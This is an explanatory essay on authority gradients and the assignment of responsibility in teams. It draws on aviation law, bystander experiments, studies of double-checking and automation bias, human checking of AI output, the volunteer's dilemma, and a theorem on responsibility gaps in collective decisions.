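# Authority gradients and the clear assignment of responsibility in teams of people and machines

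## Shared responsibility and the proposal to assign it

An authority gradient is the difference in power and status between members of a team. Safety researchers call it steep when the difference is large and shallow when it is small. They have studied it mostly in cockpits and hospitals, where junior members may hesitate to correct a senior's mistake. Older work in social psychology covers the overlapping problem that people who share a task may each check less, and feel less responsible for the result, than one person working alone. Machines that do part of the task add to the difficulty because they can act but cannot be held accountable. A common proposal is to put a named person in charge of each task, with the power to act on it. This requires a hierarchy, which can keep people lower down from speaking up.

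### An altitude error on autopilot

Suppose an airliner with two pilots is descending towards an airport in hilly country. The first officer, who is second in command, is operating the autopilot. An air traffic controller clears the flight down to 7,000 feet, but the first officer dials in 6,000 by mistake. The autopilot, working correctly, will take the aircraft down to 6,000 feet and hold it there unless somebody steps in. Crews have lost aircraft through lapses of this general kind. An article on human error in flying in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, opens with a 1972 accident in which an airliner flew into the Florida Everglades after its autopilot had disconnected and none of the flight crew noticed.

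Airlines divide cockpit work between two roles, which Becker and Ayton (2024) describe in *Effects of Flight Crew Role Assignment on Aviation Accidents and Incidents*. The pilot flying operates the controls, by hand or through the autopilot, so the first officer is "flying" even with both hands off the controls. The pilot monitoring, here the captain, watches the flight path, the aircraft's systems and the other pilot. Noticing the wrong altitude is therefore explicitly the captain's job, though the first officer should also check. Either pilot can correct the dial, and the captain can also order the correction or take over the controls. If neither does so, the captain answers for the flight as a whole.

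Everyday speech uses "responsible" for several things that are useful to distinguish. Responsibility here means the duty to see that an outcome is right, whoever or whatever carries out the action. Authority is the right and the practical power to carry out, stop or change an action. Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The captain in the example has all three, but a captain whose controls had jammed would still be responsible for the aircraft while having little practical power over it. The autopilot carries out the descent, but it owes no duty to anyone and no inquiry can punish it. Every flight on autopilot therefore involves an authority–responsibility mismatch, an arrangement in which one party carries out an action and another is responsible for its outcome.

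### The captain's position in law

US federal regulations (eCFR) cover all three ideas in a few lines. *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft and the "final authority" on it. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot in command may depart from the flight rules as far as the emergency requires, but must explain the departure in a written report if the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, asks for one. For airline flights, a separate provision in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) gives the pilot in command full control over the other crew members and their duties "without limitation", even if the pilot in command lacks the certificates those duties require.

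European law is much the same. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 923/2012* (2012) gives the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft. The companion article on responsibility, which Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) publishes in its UK form as *SERA.2010 Responsibilities*, applies to the pilot in command "whether manipulating the controls or not". In the altitude example, the captain is therefore legally responsible for where the aircraft goes, even though the first officer turned the dial.

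Strictly speaking, "captain" is a rank and "pilot in command" is a position. On most flights the same person is both, but Becker and Ayton note that two captains sometimes fly together, and that the airline then designates one of them as pilot in command.

The captain stays in command for the whole flight and decides who flies. In a few cases the captain must fly, such as in certain low-visibility conditions and at some airports, including Aspen and Funchal, but otherwise the two pilots customarily swap roles after each leg. So on the return leg the captain will probably be operating the autopilot while the first officer monitors. If the captain then dials in the wrong altitude, the law is the same as before, but the person whose job is to catch the error is now the subordinate of the person who made it.

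Until 2003 the monitoring pilot's official title was "pilot not flying". Becker and Ayton recount that the FAA replaced it that year after Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes proposed one that "described what that pilot should be doing". The change is a modest example of assigning responsibility by name, but a title does not make a pilot good at monitoring. In *Effective Monitoring* (2025), the professional body Air Pilots warned that pilots' training often gives the monitoring role too little attention, and traced many of the practical difficulties to the authority gradient between the two pilots.

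### Diffusion of responsibility

A second pilot should make a flight safer, because each pilot can catch errors the other misses. How much safer depends on whether each watches as carefully as they would alone. The best-known reason to doubt that they do comes from a very different setting, an emergency among strangers.

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) had participants overhear what sounded like a person having an epileptic seizure and recorded how quickly they reported it. Each participant believed that nobody else, one other person, or four other people could hear the seizure, with any other listeners out of sight. Participants who believed that others were listening felt less personal responsibility and reported the emergency more slowly (p < .01). According to the online psychology text *Bystander apathy*, 85% of participants responded when they believed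 they were the only listener, and 31% did when they believed four others were listening.

Darley and Latané called the effect diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each member feels less duty to act when others could act too. Participants could not see the other listeners, so they could not have been copying anyone's calm behaviour, and believing that others could act was enough to produce the effect.

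If five bystanders each had a 31% chance of acting, independently of one another, the chance that at least one of them acted would be 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%. That is almost exactly the figure for a single bystander who believes no one else can help. On these numbers, the four extra people make almost no difference to whether the victim gets help at all. The experiment suggests that a team can lose most of the benefit of its extra members, but it does not prove that groups are worse than individuals.

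Darley and Latané rejected the idea that bystanders in the experiment stayed put because they did not care. This matters for choosing a remedy, because telling one indifferent bystander "this is your job" would probably do little. As van Rossum (2019) summarises their argument, the participants who failed to report were, if anything, more emotional than those who did, and seemed torn about what to do until the moment had passed. Measures of personality and background generally did not predict who would help. Both findings favour changing the situation over looking for more public-spirited people.

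Latané and Darley later broke the decision to help into steps, which EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* describes. A bystander has to notice the event, interpret it as an emergency, decide that he or she is responsible for acting, then choose what to do and do it. The monitoring pilot's task starts with the same steps. The pilot has to see 6,000 on the display, realise that it is a mistake and not a new clearance, and decide to speak without waiting for the colleague to spot it. Naming a responsible person most directly affects the decision to step in. It could also help with noticing, if people look harder at what they know they are responsible for. It does little for a pilot who has misheard the clearance and believes that 6,000 is correct.

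The percentages from the seizure study cannot be assumed to hold in a cockpit, because the participants had no training for the emergency and no assigned duty, while pilots have both. Pilots also work side by side, so each can see whether the other is paying attention. That could make them more reliable than strangers, but it could also add a new source of error if each takes the other's calm as a sign that all is well. Experiments on people who share a checking task are a better guide to how far the effect extends.

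Social loafing, which means putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone, is easy to confuse with diffusion of responsibility. A captain who scans the instruments less often because the first officer is scanning them too is loafing. A captain who sees the wrong altitude and says nothing, assuming that the first officer is about to fix it, shows diffusion of responsibility. The same pilot may do both in a single descent, and an observer would have trouble telling which had caused a missed error. But the remedies differ somewhat. Loafing should shrink when someone can measure each person's effort, and diffusion should shrink when everyone knows who is supposed to act.

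A responsibility gap arises when nobody can fairly be held responsible for an outcome. It is a moral and legal problem, whereas loafing and diffusion are psychological. Suppose the autopilot ignored a correct setting because of a software fault that neither the pilots nor the airline nor the manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen. There would be a gap even if everyone had been fully alert, because nobody would deserve the blame. In the ordinary altitude error, by contrast, there is no gap because the law is clear about who is responsible, yet each pilot may still feel that the other is handling it. A rule that names the captain can formally close a gap, but whether it does so fairly depends on how much the captain could have done to prevent the outcome.

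### Where the term "authority gradient" comes from

On the return leg, with the captain flying, the first officer must decide that the error is their business and also tell a superior that he or she is wrong. The authority gradient can make this second step harder, but the history of the term needs some correcting.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by three Google DeepMind researchers on how AI systems should hand tasks to one another, credits the term "authority gradient" to a 1992 study by Robert Alkov and colleagues at the US Naval Safety Center. Alkov's group did not claim the term. A companion paper from the same group, printed in *Workshop on Aeronautical Decision Making (ADM)* (Adams and Adams, 1992), credits the "trans-cockpit authority gradient" to the human-factors researcher Elwyn Edwards and cites a 1988 book chapter. It also cites a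 1987 textbook by Frank Hawkins for Edwards's view that a gradient can be too flat or too steep, so the idea was in print before the 1988 chapter.

It is harder to establish how long before 1987 the idea originated. Writers often date it to the 1970s. In a discussion on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, *Trans-cockpit authority gradient* (2023), someone preparing an academic study gave the date as "1975 or 1988" and asked for the original, having found only citations of it. Nobody who replied produced it. Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm (1999) note in *The evolution of Crew Resource Management training in commercial aviation* that the Dutch airline KLM turned Edwards's 1972 research into human-factors training later that decade, so he was certainly working on related questions by then. A 1970s origin is plausible but unconfirmed. Edwards should get credit for the idea, which dates from 1987 at the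 latest, and Alkov's group for testing it against accident records.

According to Alkov and colleagues, Edwards held that two pilots work together best at some intermediate gradient, and that errors are more likely to go undetected and uncorrected when the gradient is steeper or flatter. It may be too flat between two pilots of equal rank and qualifications, which can leave it unclear who decides. It is too steep when a domineering captain flies with an unassertive first officer. The gradient depends on experience, reputation, qualifications and ability as well as rank. Albright, in the pilot's guide *Authority gradient*, adds that the difference in authority may be perceived as well as actual. A newly promoted captain may have full legal authority and still find it hard to overrule a famous veteran in the same cockpit.

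Alkov's group pointed out that Edwards never clearly defined the optimum gradient. This weakens the theory, because after almost any accident an investigator can call the gradient too steep or too flat and count the accident as evidence for the theory.

Later writers have used the term more loosely. In its *Safety Message* (2024), Australia's rail safety regulator, ONRSR, keeps the neutral meaning of a difference in power between individuals in a team. Tomašev and colleagues build harm into their definition, a situation in which large differences in capability, experience and authority "impede communication" and so lead to errors. But in the same paper they recommend steeper authority gradients for irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database, and this only makes sense with the neutral meaning. The neutral meaning is more useful here because it leaves open whether a given gradient does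 harm.

### The remedy as a set of claims

The proposal to assign responsibility looks much like the captain's position in law, extended to other kinds of work. Someone named in advance has the duty to see that the outcome is right, the authority to make it so, and the obligation to explain the result. In their account of AI delegation, Tomašev and colleagues likewise hold that handing over a task means assigning responsibility and authority with it, which brings accountability for the outcome. The proposal is hard to disagree with or test when stated this generally, but it can be tested if it is broken into the separate conditions that must hold for it to work.

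One claim behind the proposal is that naming one person as responsible raises vigilance. This is a natural inference from the bystander experiments, where participants who believed they were the only possible helper were the most likely to act. But a named captain still has a first officer who can help, and who may relax on learning that the captain will answer for mistakes. A fair test therefore has to count the errors that the whole team misses. If the captain watches more closely but the first officer stops watching, measuring only the captain would make the change look like a success.

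The named person must also have the power to act. A captain has nearly complete formal authority, but may not be able to use it in practice, because that also requires seeing what the autopilot is doing, understanding it, and having enough time to intervene. Someone who has the duty without that power can still be blamed afterwards, and an organisation may mistake having someone to blame for being safe. The claim that the named person needs this power would be weakened if people with responsibility but no means of intervening prevented as many errors as people who had both.

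Finally, juniors must still be able to correct seniors. The first officer has to speak up, which means voicing a safety concern to someone of equal or higher rank, and the captain has to act on it. Either step can fail independently, so a study that counts only how often juniors speak up misses whether seniors act on what they hear. The prediction to test is that as the gradient steepens, first officers give fewer warnings or captains ignore them more often.

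This last requirement conflicts with the other two. Giving one person the duty, the power and the blame raises that person above the rest of the team, and the greater the difference in authority, the harder it may become for the others to correct that person. The conflict may be avoidable, since a person can have final authority over a decision without being the only source of information for it. Airlines have acted on this idea since the early 1980s through crew resource management, which teaches crews to communicate, share work and challenge errors across ranks. Becker and Ayton report that the early courses focused on unassertive first officers and autocratic captains. The courses did not change the captain's legal authority.

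## Why people check less when someone or something else also checks

A redundant check is a second inspection of the same thing, by a person or a machine, meant to catch what the first missed. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) illustrates the expected benefit with an inspector who spots 70% of faulty components. A second inspector of equal skill, working independently, would catch 70% of the faults the first missed, raising the total to 91%. A third such inspector would raise it to 97.3%.

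Multiplying the two inspectors' miss rates works only if the second inspector catches the same share of the first one's misses as of faults in general. The second may catch a smaller share because some faults are hard for everybody to notice, as when both pilots have misheard the clearance, or because the second inspector looks less carefully, knowing that someone else has already looked. Assigning responsibility might help if the cause is reduced effort.

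### Why a second look comes to seem pointless

Cymek, a psychologist at the Technical University of Berlin, lists the conditions under which earlier researchers found the most social loafing. People put in less effort when nobody can tell who contributed what, when they know a colleague does the job well, and when the colleague's work duplicates their own. A redundant check deliberately duplicates work, and it often meets the other conditions too.

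After competent colleagues have set the altitude correctly a few hundred times, the monitoring pilot's next look at the display will almost never change anything. If the pilot skips it, nobody will notice, because the descent turns out the same unless there was an error to find. Checking less is a fairly sensible response to this experience, even though the whole value of the check lies in the rare case when there is an error.

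A colleague's actual record seems to matter more than their reputation. In a 1997 experiment by Conte and Jacobs, which Cymek describes, people checking a document that someone else had already reviewed spent less time on it and missed more errors when the first reviewer was highly reliable, but not when the first reviewer was less reliable. In a later simulation, inspectors searched ultrasound images of a copper part for cracks and other flaws. Those who were told beforehand that their partner was highly experienced found just as many flaws as those who weren't. The partner caught only 66% of the flaws, and the inspectors could see this for themselves.

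### A machine as the other checker

People can rely on a machine as they would on a reliable colleague. Automation bias means relying on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself, and so missing what the aid misses or following its errors. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that isolates the first kind of error well. Eighty students completed eight short "flights" on a simple computer simulation. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map. Half also had a monitoring aid that announced events and gave instructions.

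The aid stayed silent on 6 of the 100 events. Skitka had warned the students that it might, and had told them that the gauges and map were always right. Students without an aid faced the same 6 events, so any difference in misses between the groups must come from having the aid. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 events (41%), and students without it missed 0.18 (3%).

The students relied on the aid even though they underestimated it. On average, they guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. They reported trying as hard as the other group and did no better at the joystick task, so any attention the aid saved them had no visible benefit there.

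After the flights, Skitka asked the students how far they agreed that the aid "allowed me to off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Among the 39 students in this analysis, agreement correlated at 0.44 with missed events and at 0.66 with commission errors, in which a student follows a wrong instruction from the aid although the gauges contradict it. This is the experiment's most direct evidence for diffusion of responsibility towards a machine, but the students answered after the event, when some may have been explaining their own mistakes to themselves. The belief that the aid made them more accurate also correlated just as strongly with missed events, so ordinary trust in a useful tool could account for much of the pattern.

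The students often made commission errors, following an average of 3.92 of the aid's 6 wrong instructions. Professional pilots make these errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the alerting system falsely announced an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, although they had five other indicators of fire to check. Afterwards they said that an alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. According to the magazine, Skitka's explanations include loafing and diffusion of responsibility, but also deference, since people may treat a computer as an authority that knows better than they do. If so, a machine can be at the top of something like an authority gradient even though it has no rank.

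In three further studies in Skitka's report, participants read scenarios about an aircraft, a car and a nuclear plant in which a computer and the ordinary gauges disagreed. The text gave the reliability of each. With both sources in front of them, participants showed no general preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people who follow a bad instruction have usually not looked at the other evidence, rather than looked at it and discounted it. This should make a remedy easier to design, because it is easier to make people look than to change what they believe.

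The aid was still worth having. Across all 100 events, students with it responded correctly to about 89 and students without it to about 84. The aid caused extra misses only on the few events it failed to announce. A designer who considered only those events would reject a device that helped overall. But the higher average matters little if those few events are the ones that cause crashes.

### Adding a second person

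The obvious fix is to add a second person. Skitka tested this with the same simulation, comparing 48 people working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, the "pilot" operated the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The "co-pilot" helped watch for events and worked on multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Skitka told both that they were responsible for monitoring.

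Across all conditions, crews missed an average of 1.85 of the 6 unannounced events, with no detectable difference between pairs and people working alone. If the co-pilots had watched independently and as well as a lone operator, pairs should have missed only about 0.6. Pairs also followed wrong instructions as often as single operators did.

Skitka's experiment shows that, in a setting much like a cockpit, telling two people they are both responsible can fail to improve safety. It does not show what the co-pilots were doing. They may have made less effort, been absorbed in the multiplication, or seen an event and assumed that the pilot had seen it too. Only the pilot could press the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed something had to say so.

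Instructions did little better. Neither a message to "verify" each of the aid's directives nor training in which Skitka told participants that they must verify them had any effect. Training that explained the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong directives participants followed from 3.84 of 6 under the ordinary training to 2.59, but had no effect on missed events. This makes sense, because a wrong directive at least prompts a crew to look at something, whereas an unannounced event gives them nothing to verify.

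### One inspector after another

Both pilots in a cockpit watch at the same time, but in much other work one person finishes before another checks, as when a second radiologist reads an X-ray. A group of researchers in Berlin has studied this sequential checking closely and found mixed evidence of social loafing.

In 2022, Cymek and Manzey published two experiments in a simulated chemical plant. Participants juggled three tasks, including quality control, which they did either alone or as one of two inspectors in sequence. In the first experiment, the second inspector could not see the first one's verdicts (a "blinded" arrangement), and neither inspector reduced their effort. In the other, the second inspector saw the verdicts of a highly reliable partner. These second inspectors checked substantially less, increasingly so over time, and missed defects that people working alone would have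 caught. Like Skitka's students, they did not put the saved effort into the work for which they alone were responsible. First inspectors, whose verdicts somebody else would see, kept up their effort.

Cymek's 2024 experiments tested whether this carries over to people with only one task. Participants searched for the letter E among Fs in grainy images that imitated mammograms. Only one image in ten contained an E. The images were blurred except in a small window that moved with the mouse, so Cymek could record how much of each image a person uncovered and for how long.

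The first of these experiments was blinded, with 60 people in the analysis. Cymek predicted loafing by both first and second inspectors and found it in neither. On average, people working alone found 3.58 of 9 targets, first inspectors 4.47 and second inspectors 4.10, differences small enough to be chance. When Cymek combined the results of a first and a second inspector, the pair found 6.38 of 9, or 71%. Two solo inspectors would together find about 64% if their misses were independent. The pairs did better mostly because their members happened to do slightly better individually. Under the same assumption of independence, those members' own miss rates predict that the pairs would find 73%, close to the actual result. Pairs also raised more false alarms, 3.0 over 320 images against 1.6 for a person alone.

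In the second experiment, with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks that seemed to come from their partner but that Cymek had scripted. The marks were perfect for three-quarters of the session and then stopped, as if the partner had become tired. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, clearly less than the 8.9 seconds first inspectors spent, but not reliably less than the 7.6 seconds spent by people working alone. After the marks stopped, second inspectors found 3.05 of 9 targets and people working alone found 3.21, which is no real difference either. Some of the gap in time between first and second inspectors may come from first inspectors trying harder because a colleague would see their work, though that increase also fell just short of significance.

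The large effect found in 2022 mostly did not appear in 2024. With about 20 people per group, Cymek could reliably detect only large effects, so a modest drop in effort might have gone unnoticed. The more interesting explanation is workload. The 2022 participants had two other jobs to do at the same time, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments with automated systems, reports that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It also reports that complacency affects both experts and novices and that simple practice does not cure it. Cymek notes that the two sets of experiments differed in other ways too. Still, a pilot on descent or a nurse on a busy ward has a workload much more like that of the people in the chemical plant than that of someone who only has to look for the letter E.

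In all four of these experiments, two people checking in sequence still found more than one person did, even where the second person loafed. People watching at the same time can do worse. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, loafing eliminated the team's advantage unless each person expected individual feedback.

### Looking without seeing

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) complicates the idea that people simply do less, using an experiment with a robot as the first inspector. Students searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and bad soldering. Some worked alone, and others worked after a robotic arm that appeared to photograph each board and mark its defects in red. The robot was a prop, and its marks were scripted to catch every defect in the first three-quarters of the session and then miss 5 of the last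 24.

Of those 5 defects, people working alone found 4.2 on average, and people working after the robot found 3.3. The analysis covers only 42 people, and the difference is significant on a one-sided test (p = .029) but would not be on a two-sided test. This finding deserves less weight than the much larger difference Skitka found.

The experiment is valuable because the two groups were similar in several ways. Both uncovered around 90% of each image and took about the same time over it, though the formal comparison of effort covers only the period before the robot began to miss things. Both also reported working hard and agreed, to a similar extent, that they felt responsible for the task.

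Cymek and colleagues suggest that people working with the robot kept moving the window over the boards but thought less about what it revealed. They compare this with a study of airline pilots, most of whom scanned the display showing the autopilot's mode and still failed to notice that the mode was wrong for the situation. If they are right, a supervisor could not detect the problem by timing the checkers or logging which screens they opened. The result also raises a problem for the proposal to name a responsible person. These participants already felt responsible and still missed more defects, so merely telling them that the boards were their job would probably have added little.

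The robot marked 94.8% of defects over the whole session, so it would miss 52 in every 1,000. A person who checks as well as someone working alone would find about 85% of those 52, compared with 66% for a person who checks as the team members did.

| Who inspects | Defects that escape, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Person alone | about 200 |
| Robot alone | 52 |
| Robot, then a person checking as in the team | 18 |
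| Robot, then a person checking as well as someone working alone | 8 |

More than twice as many defects escape as the textbook calculation predicts. But the half-attentive person still catches about two-thirds of the defects the robot misses, so removing the person because people get complacent would be a mistake here. The bigger danger is that a factory planning for 8 escaped defects, when the real number is 18, may drop another safeguard.

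By the same arithmetic, a better machine could make the whole system worse. An improved robot might miss only 26 defects per 1,000. If its record made the person check less carefully and find fewer than about a third of those 26, more than 18 would escape, and the factory would have been safer with the old robot. The Berlin researchers did not test this, but the 1997 document experiment suggests that it could happen, because people in it checked less carefully only when the other reviewer was highly reliable.

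### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals have two nurses check certain medicines before a patient receives them, a practice that resembles these experiments but lacks control groups. The best field evidence comes from *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020), for which researchers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children in hospital.

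In a study of medication double checks, nurses nearly always did the check when the rules required it, but rarely did it independently. Most checks were "primed", meaning that the second nurse had some idea of the first one's answer before starting. Primed checks did not reduce errors or their severity compared with a check by one nurse, according to an extract from the study posted on the nursing site IVTEAM as *Double checking and medication administration errors full text*. Each primed check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

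That is worse than the laboratory results, where a second inspector who could see the first one's work still helped. One difference is that nurses often check together, so the second can be swayed by the first one's reasoning as well as by the answer. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that were already present when two nurses carried out the double check. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses had checked the incorrect step and passed it.

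Westbrook and colleagues also found that when nurses double-checked without being required to, errors were less likely and less serious, according to the charity Patient Safety Learning's summary in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020). A nurse who asks a colleague for a second look probably has a particular doubt, which gives the colleague something to look for. Or perhaps the nurses who volunteer for extra checks are more careful. An observational study cannot separate these explanations.

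The wider literature does not settle the matter. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies, only three of them randomised trials. They judged the evidence insufficient to show that double checks beat single ones, which is different from showing that they don't. According to NursingCenter's (2019) breakdown of the review, only seven of the studies tested for a link with errors, and the three good ones leaned towards a benefit. Few of the 13 separated independent checks from non-independent ones, so most could not have tested independent checking, which theory favours. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US safety organisation, responded with an article titled *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously*.

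Judicious double-checking is hard to define. *Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 Italian newborn units. Those that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked everything. Units with no double checks did not differ reliably from those that checked everything. Checking some drugs is unlikely to be more dangerous than checking none, so the difference probably arises because units that have had trouble with high-alert drugs introduce checks for them, or because units that take an interest in errors report more of them.

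*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (2026), a systematic review, points out that a completed record does not necessarily mean that anyone checked independently or thought while checking. The barriers it lists include interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and the belief that the check is unnecessary. That belief resembles the monitoring pilot's experience, because most doses are right and so most checks find nothing.

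### Checking what an AI has produced

Like the second inspector in Berlin, people who verify the output of AI systems see an answer before they decide whether to accept it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They scored each person on the last seven tables, four of which had an incorrect figure.

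Some participants only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to type in the right one. The extra work made people flag less and miss more errors, which Beck and colleagues present as a warning about how people cut corners. But it also made them reject fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was, if anything, slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. Having to type a correction therefore seems to have made people more reluctant to object without making them worse judges overall. Requiring corrections would still be a bad idea wherever a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm.

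Neither the AI's early record nor a cash bonus clearly changed how hard people looked. Participants who saw the AI get three figures wrong at the start checked no differently from those who saw it get three right. Three tables may be too few to build up or destroy confidence, whereas the people in the circuit-board experiment had watched the robot get 240 images right. A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of participants had no measurable effect, but the prize was small and most people could expect not to win it.

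Lack of ability may have limited participants more than lack of effort. They caught 82% of errors in which digits were wrong, but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules. Trying harder does not help a checker who does not know what a correct answer looks like. Every participant saw the AI's suggestions, so the experiment does not show how many errors the same people would have made unaided and is not a direct test of loafing.

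In Beck and colleagues' study, participants' existing attitudes to AI were the best predictor of their performance. Those who had been more sceptical in a survey a week earlier let fewer errors through and were more accurate overall. This fits Skitka's simulation, where students who thought the aid made more mistakes tended to make fewer themselves. Both findings are only correlations, and fewer than half of Beck and colleagues' participants had taken the survey. The sceptics also rejected more correct figures, so an organisation that used them as checkers would have to accept more false alarms.

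## Making one person answerable

The circuit-board experiment suggests that feeling responsible is not enough to make people check well. Putting one person's name to a task could still help in two other ways. It could settle who acts, so that people stop waiting for one another, or it could give the named person something to lose by not checking. The two often occur together, but they lead to different predictions about the rest of the team.

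### The volunteer's dilemma

Suppose a street loses its electricity, and the power company will send someone as soon as one resident phones. Everyone wants the power back, but nobody wants to spend twenty minutes on hold. In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described situations like this as a game, the volunteer's dilemma. Each of N people gains U if at least one of them acts, and each person who acts loses K, which is less than U. They all decide at the same time without talking to each other.

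A resident who knew that nobody else would phone would do so, since U − K is better than nothing. A resident who knew that a neighbour would phone would sit back and collect U for free. When they know neither, and nothing distinguishes one resident from another, game theorists look for a symmetric equilibrium. In it everybody waits with the same probability q, and nobody could do better by changing their behaviour. People will leave the choice to chance like this only if acting and waiting pay equally well on average. Acting pays U − K for certain. Waiting pays U unless all the other N − 1 people wait too, which happens with probability q^(N−1). Setting the two equal gives

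U − K = U × (1 − q^(N−1)), and so q = (K/U)^(1/(N−1)).

The probability that all N people wait and nobody phones is q^N, or (K/U)^(N/(N−1)). The table gives the results when the burden of acting is a fifth of the benefit (K/U = 0.2).

| People | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

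Adding people makes failure more likely, but its probability never exceeds K/U, which is 20% here. The model's figure of 33% for groups of five is close to the 31% of participants who responded in the seizure experiment when they believed four others were listening. This match is little evidence for the model, because a different K/U would have given a different figure. The model predicts that everybody helps when alone, but 15% of the participants who thought they were the only listener did not.

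Now suppose everyone on the street hears that Anna will make the call. The others have no reason to phone. Anna, knowing this, gains U − K by phoning and nothing by waiting, so she phones, and the chance of failure falls to zero. This works without any threat of punishment. The game always had N other equilibria, each with a different lone volunteer, and the announcement selects one of them. On average, Anna does as well as she did in the symmetric equilibrium, where everyone could expect U − K because phoning and waiting had the same expected value. Everyone else now gets the full U.

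The result depends on strong assumptions. Everyone has to hear the announcement and believe it. If Anna suspects that a neighbour will phone anyway, she is back in the original game. Acting also has to be worth the effort to Anna herself, and an employee who bears all the tedium of checking while customers get the benefit may need some other reason to do it. Finally, everyone has to know there is a problem, and one phone call always has to solve it. This is badly wrong for monitoring, where the effort goes into looking for a problem, and a person can look and still miss it.

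A small change to the model can account for this. Suppose the autopilot is set to the wrong altitude, and one careful look catches the error 80% of the time. The first pilot's look is then worth 0.8U. A second look changes the outcome only if the first fails and the second succeeds, which happens 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of the time, so it is worth only 0.16U. If looking takes effort equivalent to 0.2U, the second pilot is better off not looking. Naming one pilot as the sole monitor doesn't solve this, because it still leaves 20% of errors uncaught, while two pilots looking independently would leave 4%.

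Suppose instead that each pilot loses an amount F for every error he or she overlooks, even if the other pilot catches it. Looking now saves 0.8F on average, whatever the other pilot does. The second look is worthwhile if 0.16U + 0.8F is more than 0.2U, which is true once F exceeds 5% of U. A small penalty is enough because, unlike the second pilot's contribution to the joint result, it does not shrink when the other pilot is good at the job. So in the model, naming one person makes only that person check diligently, while evaluating each person separately keeps everybody checking.

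### Who could have prevented it

Logicians have studied a different question: how to arrange a joint decision so that someone can always be held responsible for the outcome. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, count a person as responsible for an outcome if, at some point in the decision process, that person had a strategy that would have prevented it no matter what anyone else did. They base this on the principle that people are morally responsible only for what they could have avoided. They credit the principle to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who formulated it in order to argue that it was false.

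Their first example is the launch of American Minuteman nuclear missiles. Only the president can order it, and then two officers sitting 12 feet apart must turn their keys at the same moment. If the missiles launch, all three people are responsible, because any of them could have stopped it. If the president gives the order and an officer does not turn the key, there is a responsibility gap, in which nobody is responsible for the failure to launch because no single person could have guaranteed a launch.

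The paper's main theorem is that a mechanism is gap-free if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. A mechanism is gap-free if, however it ends, at least one person is responsible for the result. A person is a dictator at some point in the process if, from there, they can guarantee either a Yes or a No, whatever the others do. In an elected dictatorship, every route from start to finish passes through a point at which somebody is a dictator. The dictator can be a different person on different routes, and no election is required.

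Half of the theorem is easy to prove, because a dictator could have guaranteed the opposite of whatever happened and so is responsible for it. For the other half, suppose a gap-free mechanism has a route with no dictator on it. At some point on that route, somebody must be able to guarantee an outcome, or nobody would be responsible at the end. Suppose that at the first such point, Ann can guarantee a Yes but not a No. From there, the process can end in a Yes with Ann able to guarantee a Yes throughout and never able to guarantee a No. Nobody else can guarantee a No while Ann can guarantee a Yes, and before Ann could, nobody could guarantee either outcome. So nobody could have prevented this Yes, which contradicts the assumption that the mechanism has no gap.

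The theorem can apply even when the dictator hands over the decision. In another of Naumov and Tao's examples, a university dean can settle a question alone or pass it to a committee of three that votes by secret ballot. The dean is responsible for whatever the committee decides, because the dean could have decided the other way at the outset. No committee member is responsible, because none could have guaranteed either result. A captain who lets the first officer fly is in much the same position as the dean.

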